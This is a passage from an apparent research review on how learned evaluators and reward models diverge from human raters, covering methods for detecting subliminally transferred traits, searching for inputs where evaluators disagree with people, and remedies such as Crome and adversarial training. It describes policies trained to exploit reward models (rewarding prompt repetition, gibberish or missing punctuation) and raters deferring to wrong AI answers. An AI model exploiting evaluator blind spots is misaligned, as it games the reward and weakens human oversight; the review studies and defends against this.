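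Egan and colleagues look for the trait in the changes that training makes to a student's weights. Their method, STIFLE, requires several datasets from the same teacher, each on a different task. It fine-tunes a separate copy of the model on each dataset and looks for a weight change that is similar in all the copies, because a trait should affect every task while useful skills vary from task to task.

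For example, suppose three datasets move the weights by 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 units towards a trait and by 5, 2 and 5 units towards a skill. The average change is 1 unit for the trait and 4 units for the skill. STIFLE in effect divides each average by the variance across the datasets, which gives 1 / 0.0067 ≈ 150 for the trait and 4 / 2 = 2 for the skill. The result points mainly towards the trait, even though nobody has specified what the trait is.

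To identify the trait, a researcher exaggerates the change in that direction and reads the model's answers. In the experiments, the model began to mention the hidden animal when answering unrelated questions. Removing the right amount of the change eliminated the preference with almost no loss of performance on the task. Egan and colleagues found the direction from nine tasks and tested it on a tenth. They tested only animal preferences in one model, Qwen 2.5 7B, and gave the teacher the same instruction for every task, which makes the trait unusually consistent. STIFLE always returns some direction, so a researcher has to check whether it represents a trait.

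*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a method that compares a single student's weight changes with directions that represent words in the original model. The method needs no training data.

Kim and Choi propose checking a judge before training by measuring emission and absorption on a sample of the student's outputs. In the experiments with dispositions, the three cells with the weakest absorption showed no transfer, and the other nine began to move in the predicted direction. But two of these later reversed direction, so a developer would have to repeat the check during training. The developer also needs a list of traits to check for. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that related traits tend to transfer together, which suggests that a developer who finds one should also test for the others.

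## Finding mismatches and putting them to raters

Most tests of evaluators begin with a difference that someone thought of, such as a typo, a boxed answer or a swapped fact. A computer can instead search for inputs on which an evaluator probably disagrees with people, so that raters need to judge only those. Vision scientists developed these searches to compare models of perception, and some of those models were learned evaluators.

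### Holding one score fixed

In *Maximum differentiation (MAD) competition*, Wang and Simoncelli (2008) start with two models that measure the same quality. They search for two inputs that the first model scores equally and the second scores as differently as possible, then ask people to compare them. If people easily see a difference in that quality, the first model is wrong to score the inputs equally. They then swap the models' roles and repeat the search.

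Their simplest example is the contrast of a bright square on a darker background. One model computes contrast as the difference in brightness, and the other divides that difference by the background's brightness. Suppose, with invented numbers, that brightness runs from 5 to 100 and the search starts from a square of 20 on a background of 10.

| Score held fixed | Pair found | Difference model | Ratio model |
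|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | 15 on 5, and 100 on 90 | 10 and 10 | 2 and 0.11 |
| Ratio | 100 on 50, and 10 on 5 | 50 and 5 | 1 and 1 |

If viewers agree that the first pair differs in contrast but split evenly on the second, the ratio model is better.

Photographs have too many pixels for an exact solution, so the search proceeds in small steps. Each step calculates the gradient of both scores, which is how much each pixel affects them, then removes the part of the other score's gradient that would alter the fixed score. Suppose an image has two pixels, and the fixed score's gradient is (1, 1) and the other's is (3, 1). Removing (2, 2) from (3, 1) leaves (1, −1), so brightening the first pixel and darkening the second by the same amount raises the other score without changing the fixed one. The search therefore moves through metamers of the fixed score.

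Wang and Simoncelli compared two measures of how much a distorted image differs from its original. Mean squared error averages the squared differences between pixels. SSIM, which they had helped to develop, compares brightness, contrast and structure in small windows. Five people, including one of the authors, judged 200 pairs made from ten photographs at ten levels of noise.

At low noise, nobody could tell the images in a pair apart. At higher levels, people consistently chose the same image when the squared error was fixed, so squared error didn't capture differences they could see. When SSIM was fixed, their choices were less consistent, and at high noise different people preferred different images. SSIM did better in this comparison, but that doesn't prove it is right. A visible difference is evidence against the fixed score, but failing to find one proves little because the search can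 get stuck before it reaches the most different pair.

### Quality scores that pass the usual test

A search can also examine one model at a time. Berardino, Ballé and colleagues (2017), in *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations*, look for the change to an image that should be easiest to notice according to a model, and the change of the same size that should be hardest. If f(x) is the model's internal response to image x, they calculate

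J = (∂f/∂x)ᵀ(∂f/∂x).

The eigenvector of J with the largest eigenvalue is the change that affects the response most, and the one with the smallest eigenvalue is the change that affects it least. For the eye in the four-wavelength example, the least noticeable change is (+1, −2, +2, −1), which has an eigenvalue of zero because it doesn't alter any cone's response. The model also predicts how much stronger the least noticeable change must be than the most noticeable one for people to detect it. If the eigenvalues are 1 and 100, it must be √100, or ten, times as strong.

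Berardino and colleagues trained several models on a public collection of human ratings of distorted images, so these models are learned evaluators. The researchers then measured how strong each predicted change had to be for 19 people to pick out the distorted image 75% of the time.

| Model trained on the ratings | Correlation with held-out ratings | Prediction of what people notice |
|---|---|---|
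| General network with 436,908 parameters | 0.86 | Weaker |
| VGG16, an object-recognition network, with its layers reweighted | 0.84 | Weaker |
| Model of early human vision with 12 parameters | 0.82 | Much stronger |

The usual test on held-out ratings would have selected the wrong model. The small model's structure was based on known biology, which limited what it could learn from the ratings. This limit probably helped it with unfamiliar distortions. The experiment used only six photographs, but it is direct evidence that a score fitted to human judgments can predict new judgments of the same kind while responding to the wrong things.

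The method examines only the two extreme changes for each image. *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions* (2024) points out that the method therefore can't distinguish two models that agree on those extremes but differ on the changes between them.

### Letting people's answers steer the search

These searches calculate changes from a model and show people the results. *MAME*, a method first released in 2025 (Kamao, Ono and colleagues, 2026), uses people's answers to decide which image to generate next. This is a step towards finding human metamers directly, which metamer synthesis can't do.

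A network is still needed to supply directions in which to change the image. Kamao and colleagues used an adversarially trained ResNet50 and took three directions from each of an early, a middle and a late stage. Each direction is a common pattern of variation in how the stage's filters respond together across natural images. The experiment then ran as follows:

1. Change a photograph by a set amount along one direction.
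2. Show the original and the changed version in random order for 200 milliseconds each, then show one of them again.
3. Ask whether the third image matches the first or the second.
4. Make the change smaller after two correct answers in a row, or larger after one error.

This rule settles at the level where people are right 70.7% of the time, because the chance of two correct answers in a row is then 0.707² = 50%. Eight participants each completed 1,350 trials over two days. The trials covered 54 conditions, which combined nine directions, each run forwards and backwards, with three image distances from the centre of gaze.

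Changes along the early-stage directions had to alter the image more before people noticed them. This held for four measures of image difference. The detection threshold rose by about 40% between the nearest and farthest positions for the early and middle stages, but by only about 13% for the late stage. Whether people notice a change therefore depends on viewing conditions as well as the kind of change.

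Kamao and colleagues conclude that the network's early stages match human vision less well than its later ones. Feather and colleagues found that late-stage metamers were the least recognisable, and Berardino and colleagues found that VGG16's early layers predicted what ten people noticed better than its deeper layers did. These findings can all be true because the studies measure opposite mismatches, and a network can respond to too much at an early stage and discard too much at a later one. The late stages did not respond to changes that people could see, which is excessive invariance. MAME moves only in directions to which the network responds, so it measures how much of that response people fail to notice.

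For the same reason, MAME can't find differences that people see but its guiding network misses. It also finds the limits of human perception only along the nine directions tested, out of a very large number.

### Setting two classifiers against each other

Researchers who build adversarial examples usually assume that a small change doesn't alter the right answer. That assumption failed for many of the digits that Tramèr and colleagues altered. *Controversial stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2019) avoids it by searching for an image that two classifiers label differently. At least one classifier must be wrong, so people only have to judge the finished image.

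Suppose classifier A gives an image a 90% chance of containing a 7 and a 5% chance of containing a 3, while B gives it an 80% chance of containing a 3 and a 10% chance of containing a 7. The search scores the image by its weakest condition:

min(0.90, 1 − 0.05, 0.80, 1 − 0.10) = 0.80.

It starts from noise and adjusts the pixels to raise this number, which must reach 0.75 for the image to count as controversial.

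Thirty people rated 720 of these images and 100 ordinary handwritten digits, and sixty others took part in a similar experiment with small pictures of objects. When both classifiers had learned only to tell categories apart, the search often produced images that looked meaningless to people, so both classifiers were wrong. Models that had also learned what images in each category look like predicted people's ratings best overall, but no model predicted them as well as the average rating from other people did.

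The ranking changed on the ordinary digits, where the classifiers trained only to tell categories apart did better than the winning model. Developers therefore need to test on both searched images, which show how a model behaves far from its training data, and ordinary ones, which show how often it is right on familiar inputs.

### Why text is harder to search

Gradient descent can't adjust words by tiny amounts as it does pixels, so a search has to replace whole words. With a vocabulary of 29,157 words, there are about 5 × 10³⁵ possible eight-word sequences, far too many to check. Readers can see almost any change to a text, apart from tricks such as look-alike letters, so it is usually more useful to ask whether two versions are equally good than whether people can tell them apart.

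In *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022) started with an eight-word sentence and changed one word at a time. At each position, they looked for a replacement that would make the sentence much less probable under one language model but at least as probable as the original under a second. They stopped when eight attempts in a row had failed. For slower models, they tried only the most promising words.

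In one case, the search changed "Luke has a ton of experience with winning" to "Nothing has a world of excitement and joys". This lowered the sentence's probability under GPT-2 but not under another model, ELECTRA.

One hundred people then chose which of two sentences they would be more likely to encounter. All nine models, including a simple table of two-word frequencies, predicted the choices about equally well on random pairs of sentences from Reddit. The models differed clearly on pairs chosen or written to make them disagree, and the weakest did worse than chance on the rewritten sentences. People tended to prefer the original sentence to a version that a model rated at least as probable, and this held for every model, including GPT-2, which matched people best overall.

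These models are old, and the altered sentences often read as nonsense that a modern policy would rarely write. A developer can get more realistic inputs by searching among the policy's existing responses and their paraphrases. For example, 64 responses to one prompt form 2,016 pairs, but each evaluator has to score only the 64 responses. The developer could then send raters the pairs that one evaluator scores almost equally and another scores furthest apart. This search can't find a fault that appears in none of the samples, so the developer would have to repeat it as training changes the policy.

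Researchers have begun to use this kind of selection for language models. *Sample-Efficient Human Evaluation of Large Language Models via Maximum Discrepancy Competition* (2024) generates a large pool of instructions and picks those that best separate two models, using a rule that keeps the selection varied. People then compare the two models' answers. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) adapts the approach to reward models.

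No published study appears to have synthesised metamers of a language reward model and shown them to raters. The evidence on what these models miss comes from edited answers and benchmarks, which depend on the faults that researchers thought to include. A direct test would be to search for pairs of readable responses that produce nearly the same internal state in the reward model, then ask people whether one is better.

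### Which pairs to send to raters

A developer with only one reward model can look for pairs on which its scores are uncertain. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares four ways of estimating that uncertainty. Some train several versions of part of the model and measure how much their scores vary. Another calculates the uncertainty from the comparisons used in training:

u = √(zᵀH⁻¹z), where H = λI + Σ(z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ.

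Here z is the internal state for a response, z⁺ and z⁻ are the states for the chosen and rejected responses in each training pair, and λ sets the strength of the prior favoring small weights.

The formula, applied to the difference between two responses, could help with the theoretical example in which an unseen feature always rises with quality. After 100 such pairs, with λ set to 1, the uncertainty is 0.1 for another pair of the same kind and 0.7 for a pair that differs only in the unseen feature. Raters would therefore get the second pair first, and if they split evenly, the model would learn to ignore the feature. Nobody would have to know what the feature was, as long as the pool contained a pair that separated it from quality.

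The method fails when the reward model represents two responses identically. The difference in internal state is then zero, so the calculated uncertainty is also zero, even if people can easily tell the responses apart. Training several scoring heads on the same internal state doesn't solve this, because they all get the same input. So uncertainty can help find oversensitivity, but finding excessive invariance requires another model or a person.

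| How the developer chooses pairs | What this can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Scores that are uncertain | Features that past comparisons did not separate | Differences the evaluator does not represent |
| Equal for one evaluator, far apart for another | Oversensitivity in one or excessive invariance in the other | Faults that both share |
| At random | How common each mismatch is in ordinary outputs | Rare faults, unless the sample is very large |

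*RewardUQ* found that no method of estimating uncertainty was best in every setting. For some methods, starting from a model already trained to predict preferences mattered more than the choice of method. The study measured the quality of the uncertainty estimates on existing data but did not test whether sending uncertain pairs to raters produces a better reward model.

Pairs from a targeted search can't show how common a fault is, because the search selects for failures. A developer who wants to find faults and also estimate how common they are should mix in some random pairs and report the two sets separately.

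### What existing labels can hide

Preference datasets already contain many close pairs, but forcing raters to choose one response hides them. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) audited 160,800 pairs from Anthropic's public helpfulness and harmlessness dataset, using GPT-4 Turbo to label each response as helpful or not and harmless or not. For 73% of the pairs, the labels gave no reason to prefer either response.

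People wouldn't necessarily call 73% of the pairs ties, because yes-or-no labels count two helpful answers as equal even if one is much better. But when Revel and colleagues checked some pairs by hand, the responses were often hard to distinguish, which suggests that at least some of the ties were real.

In 26% of pairs, a reward model trained partly on this dataset gave the higher score to the response that the human rater had rejected. It had also ranked most of these pairs the opposite way from the rater before training on the dataset. When GPT-4 Turbo's labels favoured one response in those pairs, they agreed with the rater only 34% of the time, compared with 86% for pairs that the reward model had ranked the same way as the rater both before and after training.

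When two models agree with each other but not with a rater, the rater may have made a mistake or the models may share a fault. The 26% therefore isn't an error rate for either the reward model or the raters. Sending these pairs to new raters would help distinguish between these explanations, especially if the raters could do more than choose a winner.

### How many judgments are enough

Suppose a developer wants to estimate the share of people who prefer response a to response b. With n independent judgments and a true share of p, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n). If p is near 50%, a margin of 5 percentage points requires

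n = 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 384.2,

or 385 judgments. With 100 judgments the margin is almost 10 points, and halving it from 5 to 2.5 requires 1,537. An estimate of 50% from 385 judgments is still compatible with a true share of 45% or 55%, which is a gap of 0.2 points in a Bradley–Terry reward model.

The judgments have to be independent. If five raters each judge 77 similar pairs, each rater's habits affect 77 answers. Suppose any two answers from the same rater have a correlation of 0.1. The standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + (77 − 1) × 0.1 = 8.6, so 385 answers give about as much information as 45 independent ones. Adding raters would help much more than collecting more answers from the same five.

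Raters can also have clear preferences on individual pairs even when the average over many pairs is near 50%, so a developer needs several judgments of each pair. If ten raters choose at random, at least nine will agree on only about 2% of pairs. In the sentence experiment by Golan, Siegelman and colleagues, at least nine out of ten raters agreed on 52% of the random pairs and 37% of the natural pairs chosen to make the models disagree. Disagreement between models may therefore partly reflect how hard a pair is for people.

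A practical design is to give many pairs to ten raters each, then collect 385 judgments on the few close pairs that matter most. The first stage removes only clear cases, because a 5–5 split among ten raters is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 19% to 81%.

### What an even split means

Even a precise estimate of 50% doesn't explain why people split. They may see no difference, see one that doesn't matter to them, or have opposite preferences. Wang and Simoncelli's experiment produced two of these cases. At low noise, participants couldn't tell the images apart. At high noise with SSIM fixed, the images were plainly different, but participants disagreed about which was better.

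Raters can also disagree because a task has more than one reasonable interpretation, which researchers call rating indeterminacy. Suppose a user asks for an explanation of inflation "for my class" without giving the students' age. A rater who imagines ten-year-olds may prefer a short answer, and one who imagines university students may prefer a detailed one. Both preferences are reasonable, so it would be wrong to treat the minority as mistaken. The disagreement also isn't evidence that the two answers are equally good for a particular class.

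A "tie" button avoids forcing people to guess, but it merges answers that a developer needs to keep apart. Separate buttons for "I can't see a difference", "I see a difference but they are equally good" and "It depends" (with space to say on what) would be more useful. Raters could also mark every response they find acceptable. A forced choice can split 100 people 50–50 whether 90 of them would accept both responses or half would accept only the first and half only the second.

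More options also make it easier for careless raters to avoid deciding. Golan, Siegelman and colleagues included 12 control pairs, each a sentence and a scrambled version of it, and replaced 21 participants who got more than one wrong. Similar pairs with an obvious winner would identify raters who press "tie" to finish sooner.

People's reports about what they can see aren't always reliable, so some follow-up tests should measure it directly.

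| Why raters split evenly | Can they match a third item to the right version? | Do they repeat their choice later? | What if someone points out the difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| They cannot see the difference | About half the time | About half the time | A preference may appear |
| They see it but do not care | More than half the time | About half the time | They usually remain indifferent |
| They have opposite tastes | More than half the time | Usually | They usually keep their preferences |
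| They read the task differently | More than half the time | Usually | They may agree once the task is clearer |

The matching test is the one used in MAME. With text, the developer would have to remove the first two responses before showing the third. Otherwise, raters could compare them letter by letter, and the test would measure what they can find by searching instead of what they notice when reading.

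Having raters make the same choice twice separates stable preferences from guesses. If everyone guesses, half will choose the same response the second time. If 40% have firm preferences but disagree with each other, and the rest guess, 70% will repeat their choice. The developer should swap the responses' positions and leave enough time between trials, because a habit of choosing the left side or a memory of the first answer would distort the result.

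Pointing out the difference to raters matters most for the first row of the table. Once told about the difference, raters will probably stay indifferent to a pattern in variable names but reject a security flaw. An explanation can also create a preference by implying that the difference is important. To measure that effect, the developer could describe a harmless difference to some raters in equally serious terms and see whether their choices change too.

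## Changing what evaluators and raters can distinguish

A developer who has found a mismatch can change which differences the evaluator responds to or which ones raters notice. The paraphrase penalty and reward clustering described earlier only make an evaluator less sensitive. The remedies below also try to add sensitivity, which is harder because someone first has to know what the evaluator or raters are missing.

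### Pairs that teach an evaluator what to notice and what to ignore

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, introduce Crome, which trains a reward model against both kinds of mismatch at once. It adds new pairs to an ordinary preference dataset:

1. A language model names five qualities that matter in an answer, such as factual accuracy and relevance.
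2. The same model rewrites existing answers so that one quality gets better or worse and everything else changes as little as possible. The better version becomes the preferred response.
3. The developer takes two answers to one question, places them under an unrelated question and labels the pair a tie.
4. A filter keeps the new pairs on which an ordinary reward model is wrong or unsure.

The rewritten answers address excessive invariance, and the ties address oversensitivity. Training applies the usual Bradley–Terry penalty to pairs with rewritten answers and the even-split penalty to ties.

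The unrelated question produces ties without requiring us to know which irrelevant features the evaluator has picked up. Suppose one answer about treating a burn is long and has headings, and another is short and plain. Both are useless as answers to "What is the capital of Peru?", but they still differ in length and layout. In the earlier two-feature example, the original data determined only that w_q + w_s ≈ 2. Under the unrelated question, the answers no longer differ in quality but still differ in the unseen feature, so the tie pushes w_s towards zero and leaves w_q ≈ 2.

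This works only if the evaluator's measure of quality depends on the question. Shen and colleagues found that some reward models' scores barely depended on whether an answer fitted its prompt. If a model represents "clearly written" the same way for every question, the tie also lowers the weight on clear writing.

Srivastava and colleagues trained evaluators based on Gemma 2 9B and compared Crome with ordinary training and with RRM, an earlier method that adds answers from other questions. Some evaluators score each response separately, and others read two responses and choose one. The researchers rebuilt reWordBench's altered inputs because its creators had not released them. The table shows percentage accuracy.

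| Evaluator and training | Held-out pairs from the training source | RewardBench | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores one response, ordinary | 74.6 | 79.1 | 61.5 |
| Scores one response, RRM | 74.8 | 83.5 | 65.7 |
| Scores one response, Crome | 74.0 | 85.5 | 69.8 |
| Compares two, ordinary | 74.6 | 81.2 | 60.0 |
| Compares two, RRM | 75.2 | 82.5 | 64.7 |
| Compares two, Crome | 74.0 | 87.8 | 72.7 |

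A developer who tested Crome only on held-out pairs from the training source would have rejected it. Crome does better on the other two tests, but only part of its gain on altered inputs reflects greater robustness. For the evaluator that scores one response, accuracy rose by 8.3 points on the altered inputs in reWordBench and by 6.3 points on the unaltered benchmark, so the drop between the two shrank by only 2 points. For the evaluator that compares two responses, the drop shrank by about 6 points.

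Every version of Crome with ties did better than a version with only the rewritten answers. Srivastava and colleagues also tried making ties by rewriting the worse answer until its content matched the better one's. Those ties gave the best results on altered inputs, while ties made with unrelated questions gave the best results on RewardBench.

To test the effect on outputs, they used the evaluators to select the best of several responses. With 32 responses, GPT-4 preferred Crome's selection in 45% of cases and the ordinary evaluator's in 22%, with ties in the rest. But on a set of harmful requests, selecting from more responses made the results less safe with every evaluator. As the number of responses rose from two to 32, the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 32% to 39% with Crome and from 33% to 42% with the ordinary evaluator.

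The paper also proves, for a simplified reward, that irrelevant features only slightly increase the amount of data required. With k relevant features, ℓ irrelevant ones and m examples, the error includes a term proportional to √(log(k + ℓ) / m). If k is 5, raising ℓ from 100 to 10,000 increases this term by only about 40%. The proof assumes that improving a quality doesn't change the irrelevant features. This is often untrue of real answers, since a clearer answer may also be longer.

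Generating the pairs is the main extra work. Crome starts with about 60,000 comparisons, produces roughly ten times as many rewritten pairs, and keeps enough of them to make the final dataset about 3.5 times the original size. When Srivastava and colleagues replaced the rewriting model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, with the weaker Gemma 3 27B, accuracy on altered inputs fell from 72.7% to 67.9%, which was still above RRM's.

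The filter may also concentrate labelling errors. Suppose 5 of every 100 rewritten pairs have the wrong label, and the ordinary reward model confidently agrees with the label on 80% of the other 95. If it disagrees with all 5 wrong labels, the filter keeps those 5 pairs and 19 correctly labelled ones, so the error rate rises from 5% to 21%. Crome checks pairs before filtering them, which should reduce this effect, but a check by a language model can miss the errors that the rewriting model made.

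### Training on responses that exploit the score

Crome starts from existing answers, whereas *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) trains a second policy to look for responses that score too highly. The policy's reward is R₁ − λR₂, where R₁ is the score from the reward model under attack, R₂ is the score from another reward model, and λ is around 10. This formula applies only when R₁ is above the average for ordinary responses. The policy therefore learns to write responses that the model under attack scores well and the other model scores very badly.

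It found a different weakness in each of three large reward models. Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt, Llama-Nemotron 70B to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and Nemotron 340B to text without punctuation. Four people compared some of these responses with ordinary ones and agreed that the exploiting response was worse in 100% of cases for Skywork, 83% for Llama-Nemotron 70B and 79% for Nemotron 340B.

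People easily recognize gibberish, so these responses are not metamers for them. In many of the pairs, the evaluator and the raters both distinguish the two responses but rank them in opposite orders. Training on the pairs mainly corrects for visible faults that don't lower the score or that raise it, so it is closer to a remedy for excessive invariance than for oversensitivity.

Bukharin and colleagues then trained smaller reward models, adding about 1,000 pairs in which an ordinary response beats an exploit. After two rounds, the same search no longer found exploits that worked. Policies trained on these reward models kept improving for two to three times as many steps as policies trained on ordinary reward models. Their best performance was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was that training stayed stable for longer. The procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary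 training.

The longer stable training suggests that the method also helps against exploits the developer did not train on, because an ordinary policy's search for high scores is not limited to the exploits in the training data. Crome provides similar evidence, since it improved accuracy on most of the altered inputs in reWordBench without training on those alterations.

The protection also appears to be narrow. Exploits for one large reward model worked only weakly, or not at all, on the others, so a developer cannot collect one set of exploits and reuse it across models. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made policies worse, probably because the exploits were too similar to each other. The method also cannot find a response that both reward models wrongly score highly.

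The evidence for stability also has a weakness, because when the method used real preference data, AI judges and another reward model measured stability. One of those judges, Llama 405B, had recognised only 24% of the exploits against Llama-Nemotron 70B as worse, while people recognised 83%. If a trained policy drifted towards a similar fault, the judge might miss it. A developer should also check whether the reward model has become less sensitive to small changes that matter, as some adversarially trained image classifiers did.

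### Asking what is alike before asking what is better

From quality comparisons, an evaluator learns only about the features that affected raters' choices. It can learn which features people perceive at all from similarity judgments, and several later evaluators could use the results.

Robotics researchers tried this first for learning rewards. Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SIRL*, showed people three movements of a robot arm and asked which two were most alike. They trained a network to place similar movements close together. If d is the squared distance between two movements in the network's representation, the penalty for each answer includes terms of the form

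max(d(similar pair) − d(one of the pair, odd one out) + α, 0).

Suppose α is 1 and the network places the similar pair 1 unit apart and the odd one out 2 units from one of them. The term is max(1 − 4 + 1, 0) = 0, so nothing needs to change. If the distances were swapped, the term would be 4 − 1 + 1 = 4, and training would move the similar pair closer together and the odd one out farther away. After learning the representation, the researchers trained a reward model on top of it with ordinary comparisons.

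In simulations with four features that mattered, 1,000 similarity answers gave better representations than the same number of preference answers. In the more complex simulation, similarity answers had no clear advantage when there were only 100 of them. Representations learned from preference answers were often worse for learning new preferences than random ones, probably because they had captured features that merely accompanied the preferred movements, an instance of the theoretical problem of confounded features.

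The gain was smaller with real people. Ten participants each answered 100 similarity questions about movements that varied in height above a table and distance from a laptop. The representation learned from their answers predicted these features about twice as well as a random one and modestly improved predictions of each person's preferences. It worked almost as well for people whose answers the researchers had left out, so a developer may be able to collect the answers once and reuse them.

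Some participants noticed that movements looked similar or different depending on the viewing angle. Any metamers that the display creates can therefore affect similarity judgments, as with the robot hand that only appeared to reach for an object. Bobu and colleagues had also told participants which two features to consider, which made the task easier than it would be if nobody knew which features mattered.

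The largest test of the idea used images. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) started with 4.7 million answers from 12,340 people asked to pick the odd one out of three pictures. The answers cover 1,854 objects, too few to retrain a large model directly, so they built a teacher by adding a learned linear transformation to an existing vision model, which made its distances between images fit people's choices. The teacher predicted 61.7% of held-out choices. Guessing would give 33%, and disagreement between people limits any model to about 67%.

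The teacher model then labelled 10 million new sets of three photographs, and the researchers trained other vision models to reproduce its answers. The labels were probabilities rather than single choices, so these models also learned which cases people would find hard.

The improvement was largest for broad categories. Before training, an ordinary image classifier might place a lizard near plants because of its colour and texture. On choices between broadly different things, the models agreed with people 36% to 57% of the time before training and 66% to 69% afterwards. Individual people agreed with the majority 62% of the time. Training also raised accuracy in 32 of 40 tests that gave a model one example of each category, and by up to 9.5 points on photographs that models tend to misclassify but people don't.

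This training addresses both directions of mismatch, because it moves apart things that people separate and brings together things that they group. But the tests used natural photographs. A network can agree with people on these and still have metamers that people can't recognise, so the results don't show that the hidden mismatch shrank. The teacher also can't separate images that the original model represents identically, because it only transforms that model's internal values.

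### How far this reaches language

Muttenthaler and colleagues suggest that language models may have similar gaps in how they organise broad categories. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence about single words. It compares the majority's answers to 2,539 questions of the form "Is A or B closer in meaning to C?" with the distances between the words' representations in 32 language models. At least 17 people answered each question.

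The best models matched the majority about 82% of the time, the same as the average person. Some disagreements were consistent. For example, most people thought "meow" was closer to "cat" than "rat" was, but every model without instruction training chose "rat". Still, these language models had much less room for improvement than the vision models.

The models did worse at predicting how divided people were. The correlation between a model's relative distances and the strength of human agreement stayed below 0.4. For an evaluator, the strength of agreement matters at least as much as the majority choice, because the evaluator has to identify which differences people barely notice or don't care about.

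A model's answers also didn't always reflect the information in its internal state. Distances in Llama 3.2 1B's internal state matched the majority on 80% of questions, but its written answers matched on only 48%. Better internal structure would therefore not guarantee a better AI judge. Linhardt and colleagues suggest training language models on such judgments but do not test this.

The step from words to whole responses is larger still. Given a short correct answer, a long correct one and a long wrong one, some people would pair the two long answers and others the two correct ones. A developer would have to specify what kind of similarity matters, for example by asking which two answers would be equally useful to the person who asked. That makes the question less general, and raters would again have to judge correctness, which they already find difficult. Comparing three long responses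 also takes longer than comparing three pictures.

### Showing raters evidence

A rater may miss a false claim because checking it would take too long, and retraining the evaluator doesn't fix that. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025) tested ways of helping people check 1,918 sentences from Gemini's responses. Its AI system searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. The system judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for individual raters without help.

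People still did better than the AI on the 280 sentences where it was least confident. The majority vote of several raters was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI. Using the human vote for these sentences and the AI for the rest gave 89.3% accuracy overall, better than either alone.

The researchers then gave different groups of raters different parts of the AI's output. For the 280 difficult sentences, individual accuracy rose from 69.3% without help to 73.3% when raters saw only search results and quotations. None of the other eight forms of help produced a significant improvement. When raters also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they were right about 85% of the time when the AI was right, but did significantly worse than unassisted raters when it was wrong. Quotations alone helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Showing raters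 a debate with two opposing AI explanations neither helped nor harmed their accuracy.

Combining the AI with the votes of raters who saw quotations raised overall accuracy from 89.3% to 91.3%. Practice may explain part of this gain, because the assisted votes came from a later round open to people who had already done the task. In a third round, with more experienced raters, the quotations no longer helped, and showing raters the AI's verdict and confidence lowered accuracy. A developer therefore can't assume that assistance that worked in one test will keep working.

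Assistance can clearly help when a task consists of finding and checking specific facts. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for checking court documents in debt cases. Reviewers with the assistant made 62% fewer errors about one balance, 47% fewer about the date of the last payment and the legal time limit, and 48% fewer about the debtor's address. They also worked 24% to 34% faster. However, the cases contained few real defects, so some apparent changes in the number reviewers caught depended on one or two cases.

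### When help hides the assistant's mistakes

A larger trial found that assistance can leave average accuracy almost unchanged while removing the corrections that make human raters useful. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgments from 416 raters on 3,957 questions about facts, bias, deception and unsafe actions by AI agents, and combined three raters' answers by vote.

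Some raters saw up to three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet, each with a short reason. The researchers shuffled the order and hid the model's confidence to discourage raters from simply accepting its top answer. Others worked through a series of smaller questions, many of which Gemini had already answered. The table compares both forms of help with no help.

| | No help | Candidate answers from Sonnet | Smaller questions from Gemini |
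|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all questions | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Accuracy where Sonnet alone was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | – |
| Accuracy where Gemini alone was wrong | 36.2% | – | 21.8% |

Sonnet on its own answered 34.7% of the questions incorrectly. Unassisted raters got 36.7% of those right, so they could have corrected its answer to 12.7% of all the questions. When raters had candidate answers, that share fell to about 7.1%. They gained nearly as much on the questions Sonnet had answered correctly as they lost on the others, so their overall accuracy hardly changed.

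The effect of help varied a lot between tasks. Candidate answers and smaller questions each raised accuracy by more than 30 points on a set of questions about bias, but candidate answers lowered it by 26 points on a factual test. The assistant had no access to search on that test, which probably made its suggestions worse. Raters recognised 89.7% of detailed unsafe plans as unsafe without help, 84.9% with the smaller questions and 81.2% with candidate answers.

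Offering raters alternatives didn't prevent the problem. When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but a correct one was on the list, raters who chose from the list picked the correct one only 11% of the time in a test about lying and 16% in a test about emotional understanding. In a test of cultural knowledge, Gemini had filled in 96% of the smaller questions, so raters mostly reviewed its work. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons between conditions don't prove that the help caused the changes.

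The results fit a warning in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) that raters who receive an answer with a persuasive explanation may always defer to the assistant. They also suggest that the quotations did better because they gave raters something to check rather than an answer to accept. Neither trial tested highlighting the differences between two responses, which would be a more direct way to help raters who compare them.

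### How remedies copy blind spots

Assistance addresses the rater's side of the mismatch. If it works, raters can see a difference they used to miss, and an evaluator can learn it from their answers. Assistance does not help an evaluator that cannot represent the difference.

Training methods have the opposite limit, because they rely on somebody's judgment of which differences matter. Two programs might differ only in a subtle security flaw. If Crome's language model doesn't list security among its five qualities, no rewritten pair will train the evaluator to look for such flaws, and ties between programs under unrelated questions may train it to ignore them. Adversarial training won't find the flaw either if both reward models miss it. The earlier dilemma about enforcing invariance remains, except that what to ignore now depends partly on the developer's language model.

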